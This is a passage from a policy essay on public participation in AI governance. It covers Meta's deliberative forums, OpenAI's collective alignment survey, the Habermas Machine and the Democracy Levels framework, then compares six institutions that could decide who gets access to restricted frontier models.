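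Neither result shows that the model follows the public's principles. Huang and colleagues could not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. The public's text also doesn't specify what the model should do when two principles conflict, since participants voted on each statement separately.

The model was for research. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model that it did deploy.

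### Meta's weekend forums

Meta's forums used deliberative polling. In this method, organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed the work.

Meta's October 2023 Community Forum was about chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 1,545 took part. Over a weekend, they considered 38 proposals on questions such as whether a chatbot should seem human. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys without joining the discussions, which helped the researchers separate the forum's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

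The method measures how people in each country rate each proposal before and after the discussions, weighted to match the population, and doesn't try to produce a common text. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that a majority thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers if people were informed. After the discussions, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain.

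Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the forum helped a team of designers choose a more neutral default for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. This may well be true, but nobody outside the company can tell what the designers would have chosen without the forum.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes a later forum that asked nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey how proactive such agents should be. In November 2025 Meta held the next forum jointly with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from India and the United States, favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final step.

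Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the exercise "public consultation" and lists the findings, but doesn't name any product that changed. Stanford has announced a 2026 forum with more companies.

### OpenAI's grants and its survey

In 2023 OpenAI started a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public views on how models should behave. The grants didn't commit the company to following the results.

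Two years later, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Each participant looked at between five and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants didn't read the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave.

OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

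OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes to the document and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. Employees then reviewed the proposals alongside the company's safety policy and product plans. They adopted some, postponed some and rejected others.

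OpenAI acknowledges the weak points. It chose the requests, and what counted as disagreement depended partly on how its model interpreted a vague document. It also never showed participants the final proposals. A person who ranked one answer about an election above another might not have wanted the general rule that OpenAI inferred from that ranking.

### A language model drafts the group's statement

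Google DeepMind researchers tested a more ambitious use of AI with the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

Each member of a small group wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a draft. The members then criticised that draft, and the system used their criticisms to write new versions.

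The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views also tended to converge. Results were similar with a demographically representative sample of the British public.

A 56% preference is a modest lead, though the machine could serve many more groups at once than a human mediator. A more serious limit is that the machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believes that an AI model can't write attack code, the machine can produce a clear and popular statement based on that mistake. Agreeing on a statement also doesn't commit anyone to act on it.

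### Thousands of people in 70 countries

The Collective Intelligence Project has since widened its work. Its *Global Dialogues Challenge* describes a continuing effort to collect the views of thousands of people in more than 70 countries, with data that anyone may use. This is much closer to the range of people a frontier model affects than a sample of Americans is. One round covered trust in AI agents and was linked to the forum that Meta and the other companies had joined, according to the project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. But the project doesn't own a frontier model, so its findings have an effect only if a developer or a government chooses to use them.

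### Advice and power

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework sorts such exercises into six levels by how much power the organisation gives up. The examples in the last column apply it to a choice between vetted access (V) and general access (G).

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The developer chooses |
| 1 | Gives advice | A forum recommends G, and the developer does as it likes |
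| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the developer changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand | The forum picks G, and the developer may veto it only if the model fails a named test |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The forum picks G, and the developer must follow unless this is unlawful or impossible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically in stated conditions | Any model above a set level of cyber skill goes to a forum |
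| 5 | Also controls how and when such processes happen | The public system decides which models need a forum and how to run it |

They put Anthropic's public constitution and Meta's forums at level 1. OpenAI's survey belongs there too, since the company's staff decided which proposals to adopt. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by fixing in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's text, and level 3 by promising to adopt the result.

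Companies can go further when they want to. Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions about whether individual posts stay up, a process Ovadya and colleagues rate as level 4. But the board isn't designed to represent the public, and its opinions on Meta's general policies are only advice.

Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, thinks companies treated many of the early exercises as optional extras, "easily siloed away from core governance" (*Toward Representative AI Governance*, 2026). Rose's view deserves some weight because Rose strongly supports public input and saw a large programme from inside. The essay's evidence that public input rebuilds trust is weaker. It cites a rise in Taiwanese citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, which a former digital minister links to new ways of consulting the public. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and kept COVID-19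 largely under control in 2020.

A government could give public input more force through its purchasing. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a randomly chosen council of 100 citizens select three constitutions, and that developers adopt one if they want federal contracts. That would give the council real power over how models behave, but not over who gets access to them.

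Giving participants more power isn't always an improvement. If they are badly informed or unrepresentative, a binding vote commits the company to a bad decision, whereas the company can ignore bad advice. Ovadya and colleagues therefore want organisations to check the quality of a process before giving it more power.

### Behaviour and access

Rules about a model's behaviour partly determine what its users can access. For example, a constitution that requires a model to refuse requests for attack code limits which capabilities its users get. Meta's 2023 forum came close to the subject of access with a question about whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with chatbots.

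But none of these exercises decided which organisations could use a restricted model, where or from what date, and none bound a company's decision to release one. Anthropic published its experiment with public input more than two years before it chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview, but it isn't known to have used anything similar to choose them.

This is odd, because the case for asking the public about access is stronger. Ovadya and colleagues think an organisation has most reason to share a decision when it burdens outsiders, when those people can't easily avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify the trouble. A user who dislikes a chatbot's tone can often switch to another, but a hospital can't opt out of attacks by people who use a published model. A company also risks less by sharing decisions about tone. It loses little by making a default more neutral,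 but could lose customers or control by letting a forum choose between V and G.

The methods would have to change for such a choice. Group-aware consensus finds what nearly everyone accepts, and Huang and colleagues' participants mostly agreed about chatbots. The three blocs that produced a voting cycle over open weights (O), V and G are a much harder case. Suppose each bloc forms its own opinion group, accepts its first two choices and rejects its third. Every option then scores 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, because each is some bloc's last choice. The resulting text might say that hospitals deserve protection but leave out the dispute about how to protect them.

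### Who takes part, and who sets the agenda

A random sample of 1,002 people can estimate a national average with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Critics often object that a thousand people can't speak for a country, but that objection is stronger for smaller groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Even if both groups were random samples, their margins of error would be about seven and 14 points.

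Recruitment is a bigger problem than sample size. Only about 9% of the people YouGov interviewed ended up in Meta's 2023 forum. People in the comparison group had also said they were interested, so comparing the two groups can't show how either differs from people who would never volunteer. Weighting corrects for differences in age, gender and education, but not for an unusual interest in technology. OpenAI's participants all had to read English, which excluded most of the world.

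A representative sample may also be the wrong one for decisions about access. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members among 1,000 participants, even if the decision affected them more than anyone else. A forum on vetted access might need to recruit extra people from hospitals, utilities and open-source projects, and someone would then have to decide how much their votes should count.

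The sponsor's choices also matter. Meta picked the four countries, all with large numbers of Meta users. An advisory committee usefully vetted the briefing material, but participants still became more positive about AI. The comparison group can help show that the forum caused this change, but not whether participants had learned something true or the material was biased towards the sponsor.

Polis gives participants more freedom because they can write their own statements. Huang and colleagues doubt that their 21 starting statements, out of 275 in total, made much difference, since mainly the earliest voters would have seen them. But participants couldn't change the subject. The organisers had asked for rules of chatbot behaviour and removed irrelevant statements, so they would probably also have removed a proposal about who should be allowed to use Claude.

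### Secrets and speed

Some facts about a powerful model are secret, so a company can't share them with a large group of the public. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tests a possible way around this. People tell an AI agent what they care about, and the agents deliberate on their behalf. In principle, the agents could see private information that the people can't.

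In a study of 746 people, most preferred to take part themselves, but they liked the agents better than giving their views to a single AI model. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

These figures measure how people felt about the process, not whether an agent would use secret information as its owner would have wanted. The owner couldn't check that without seeing the secrets. Prabhu also found that agents had more influence when they were instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative. A participant who knew this could gain an advantage, much as a voter can by misreporting a ranking.

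A forum could decide many access questions without seeing secret information. It wouldn't need to know how a model breaks into computers to decide whether rural hospitals should get access before banks, or how much risk to accept in return for earlier access.

The objection that public forums are too slow is fair in an emergency. No forum could have met in the ninety minutes between the June directive and Anthropic's suspension of its models. Even an ordinary forum takes months. Meta's 2023 forum met on 28 and 29 October, and Stanford published the results the following April.

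But most access decisions allow more time than that directive did. Anthropic took about two months to expand its Mythos programme, long enough for a weekend of discussion if the participants had already been recruited. A forum can also set priorities before a model exists, so that officials or developers need only apply them when it arrives. Those priorities would need regular review. Stanford's participants discussed Colorado's AI law in October 2025, and Rose reports that the state had repealed and replaced it by the following June.

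## Which institution could set the access rules?

A public forum can set priorities for access, but somebody has to apply them when a developer wants to add users and an official wants to stop it. By the end of 2026, proposed institutions ranged from a developer bound by its own published rules to an agency run by many states. Governments already held a few of the powers such an institution would need.

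### Powers over access and duties to audit

An official with power over access can end access to a model, limit who may use it, or forbid its release. An audit requirement only obliges a developer to let someone check its work. An auditor who finds a model unsafe can report it, but the model stays available unless the developer or an official acts on the report.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had power over access to general-purpose models, such as Claude and the GPT series, from any company that offers them in the EU. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although this is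 worded as a request, the Commission can fine a company that ignores it.

The AI Office, the Commission department that does this work, may hold talks with the developer first. Developers also get the procedural rights that EU product law gives manufacturers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Except in urgent cases, these include at least ten working days to respond before officials act, far longer than Anthropic had in June.

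So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Sources differ on whether it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) or 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It asked leading developers about security and outside evaluation, and sent other requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. As of early December, there were no reports that the Commission had restricted a model.

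The office was adding only 38 people to monitor companies around the world, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), though it can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission can take a model away from Europeans, but nothing in Article 93 lets it add a French hospital to Anthropic's access list.

The American state laws deal with disclosure and outside checking. California's SB 53, which is already in force, makes large developers publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their tests. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. Neither law provides a way to decide who gets on a developer's access list. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would build on both and require an outside audit every year. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the audit would test whether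 a developer had followed its own framework, not whether its public report was complete. A developer could therefore pass with an access list that nobody outside the company understood.

The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, is weaker still. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on each model, a company team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The Accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no detailed standards for the auditors. CNA reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim for the board committee to have met. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company fails to act.

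### Six ways to decide

The smallest change would be to leave the developer in charge of the list, but hold it to published criteria and let an outside panel overrule its decisions. Anthropic already publishes some criteria for its cyber programme, and Meta accepts binding decisions about individual posts from its Oversight Board, so a company could set up such a panel without a new law. The rural hospital could then appeal to the panel. But the developer would still write the criteria and probably pay the panel, and its promise wouldn't bind a rival that published its own model's weights.

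Under executive review, officials examine models using powers the president already has, as in the secret framework that followed the June order. The best argument for this is that only the government has classified intelligence about attackers. Khan accepts that but notes that using this intelligence to test models requires clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form. The White House has begun to consult more widely. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new "Super Intelligence Force" will coordinate with consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers, among others, and report within 120 days of its creation in October. The force has no announced role in choosing who gets access.

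A licensing agency created by statute could have a firmer mandate. Anthropic (2026) sets out one version in its Advanced AI Framework. It would license the independent evaluators and leave open how strong the agency's power over models should be. In the most developed option, the agency could act on four violations:

- the developer hasn't published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
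- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic's suggested safeguards include requiring the agency to go to court for these and preventing it from acting on its own estimate of the risk. The rules would cover developers that use more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. They would not cover a small laboratory that published a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic partly concedes this by suggesting that a threshold based on capability could come later.

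Congress has considered similar powers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). A Senate draft also included a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November and voters cared about AI, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

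Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a regulator that industry pays for and government supervises. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American brokers. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that laboratories voluntarily share frontier models for up to 30 days before release so they can be tested. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The requirement would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt less capable ones. Hassabis told Axios that most of the regulator's board should be independent (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

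Hassabis's plan is attractive because it covers open weights (O), but a single pass mark is a poor way to set access rules. A model might be safe enough for vetted access (V) but too dangerous for general access (G), so the regulator would need a separate pass mark for each option, with the strictest for O.

A citizens' assembly could settle the questions of value beforehand. Randomly chosen people would hear evidence and decide on principles, such as whether hospitals should get access before banks, and an expert body would apply them to each model. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens began considering abortion law in November 2016, and the country voted in a referendum in May 2018. This is encouraging evidence that ordinary people can deal with a bitter subject. But the process took eighteen months, so an assembly on access would have to start well before the dispute it was meant to settle.

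The most ambitious proposal is an international agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert it to weapons. National regulators would decide on releases, while the agency would monitor their rules and help share access and benefits. States without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that this threat works only while frontier training needs huge numbers of those chips.

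The tables compare the six. Where a proposal leaves something open, the entry gives the most likely arrangement or marks the gap.

| Arrangement | Who is represented | Who sets the agenda | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with outside appeal | The developer, and applicants who appeal | The developer | The developer, unless the panel overrules it |
| Executive review | Federal agencies and the companies they consult | Officials, with developers | Nobody under the June order; officials under export law |
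| Agency created by statute | Voters, through Congress | Congress, then the agency | A court, at the agency's request |
| Industry-funded regulator | Independent experts, industry, government, open-source developers | The regulator, with laboratories' help at first | Nobody at first, later the regulator |
| Assembly and expert body | A random sample of citizens | Whoever convenes the assembly, then its members | The expert body, within the assembly's principles |
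| International agency | Member states | Member states | National regulators |

| Arrangement | Are reasons published? | Can excluded organisations appeal? | How fast can it act? | Does it reach open weights and foreign developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with outside appeal | Yes | Yes | Days or weeks | No |
| Executive review | Not in 2026 | No | Hours to 30 days | Open weights reportedly not; foreign developers unclear |
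| Agency created by statute | Mostly | No, only developers can | Weeks or months, faster in an emergency | Yes, if the developer is large enough |
| Industry-funded regulator | Not specified | Not specified | Up to 30 days | Yes, for frontier models in the US market |
| Assembly and expert body | Yes | If the principles allow it | A year or more for principles, then weeks | As far as the law behind it does |
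| International agency | Not specified | Not specified | Years or decades to set up | Yes, through member states' own rules |

A "yes" in the last column has its limits. An American regulator could stop an American cloud company from offering a dangerous Chinese model, but the weights would still be on the internet, and a ransomware gang could use them even if the model hadn't passed.

### From 50 organisations to 120

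Suppose a developer has 50 organisations in a vetted programme and wants to add 70 more, all of them American. A security agency objects that the developer has too few chips and that a larger programme is more likely to leak. An allied state asks for ten places for its hospitals and grid operators.

Executive review could be over in a week. The security agency would take its objection to colleagues in the same government. As in the Mythos dispute, an informal objection might be enough to make the developer wait, without anyone counting the chips or giving the 70 organisations a reason. The ally would negotiate government to government, so its ten places could become part of a bargain over tariffs or troops. The Economist warns that America has used its allies' military dependence as leverage and could do the same with AI. It also suggests that an ally can bargain back, for example by hosting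 data centres in return for the models Americans get.

The agency in Anthropic's proposal would not consider the chip shortage, because it isn't one of the four violations. Leaks might matter, because the agency could ask a court to limit access if the evaluator found that the larger programme posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Otherwise the developer could admit all 70, whatever the security agency thought. The ally would have no claim, since the proposal protects developers, but not applicants, from unequal treatment. The developer would still decide who was in the programme, including whether to add the ten hospitals and grid operators.

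An assembly could have dealt with the list itself. Suppose it had already adopted three principles: an outsider must measure the developer's capacity, a fifth of new places go abroad, and applicants with the least protection come first. The expert body's auditor finds enough chips for 40 new members now and 30 more in three months. The body therefore admits 32 American and eight foreign organisations immediately. The ally's ten applicants compete with applicants from other countries for those eight places. If the security agency thinks an applicant will leak, it must name the applicant and give evidence, in private if necessary.

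After three months the programme reaches 120 organisations, but only 56 of the newcomers are American. At least 14 of the organisations the developer chose have lost their places, and they will want to know why an assembly they never met preferred foreign ones. The expert body can at least point them to a principle that was public before they applied. If the assembly had set the foreign share at zero, though, the ally would have done no better than under the other two arrangements, and perhaps worse than in a private bargain.

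### Would the large companies run it?

A regulator can come to serve the firms it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. AI firms already have a chance to shape their regulator, because three prominent designs for American regulation came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind. The most important difference is that OpenAI's evaluator couldn't block a release, whereas the other two designs would allow for that power.

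Khan argues that a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology. OpenAI wants the government's testing centre to develop its methods with the companies it tests, and Hassabis's regulator would also begin that way. Funding adds to the problem. If five laboratories each paid a fifth of a regulator's budget and were free to leave, the regulator might lose 20% of its income by failing one laboratory's model.

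Small companies also object that review costs weigh more heavily on them. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. If a review cost $5 million, it would take 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget but 10% of a $50 million one. Exempting weaker models, as Hassabis proposes, would delay that cost until a start-up's models were strong enough to need review.

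Most of these problems have decent solutions. A compulsory levy proportional to revenue would stop laboratories from threatening to leave and would charge start-ups less. Hassabis wants the regulator to eventually write tests that the laboratories haven't seen. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random, so that a company can't choose a lenient one. American administrative law already requires agencies to publish proposals for binding rules, take comments and explain changes. These measures wouldn't stop former laboratory staff from dominating the regulator, because few other people have the skills.

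Capture can also happen without a regulator. The coalition that asked the White House to publish its framework (more than 25 groups, according to Stan) argued that secrecy entrenched the largest laboratories.

### Secrets and queues

Every arrangement that tests for dangerous capabilities would have to keep some evidence secret, but somebody other than the parties can still inspect it. Under a draft EU procedure, companies would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A similar rule could let the lawyer for a hospital that was denied access see why an agency had called the hospital a security risk. Khan suggests that developers file uncensored copies of their reports with the regulator and that somebody rule on disputed deletions. Neither method lets the public read the file, but both are much better than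 asking everyone to trust the official who wrote it.

Delay is harder to fix, because a review takes skilled people. Suppose that each month a testing centre can finish two reviews and companies submit three models. After a year, 12 models are waiting, which is six months of work. OpenAI's answer is a deadline, after which a company may release its model even if the centre hasn't finished. But in this example companies would release a third of their models without a completed review, and that share would rise if they submitted more models each month.

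Anthropic's proposal offers a better method for emergencies. Officials could act at once against an imminent catastrophic risk, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. In ordinary reviews, if the centre misses its deadline, the developer should be able to go ahead with V or G, which officials can later reverse, but should have to keep waiting for O. Open-source developers would reasonably object that an underfunded centre could then block them indefinitely by being slow. Letting them ask a court to decide after, say, 90 days would give the centre a reason to finish.

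Congress could also cause a delay itself, because the Senate draft would override state AI laws. Khan warns that if this happened before the federal tests existed, nothing would replace the state rules in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was in operation.
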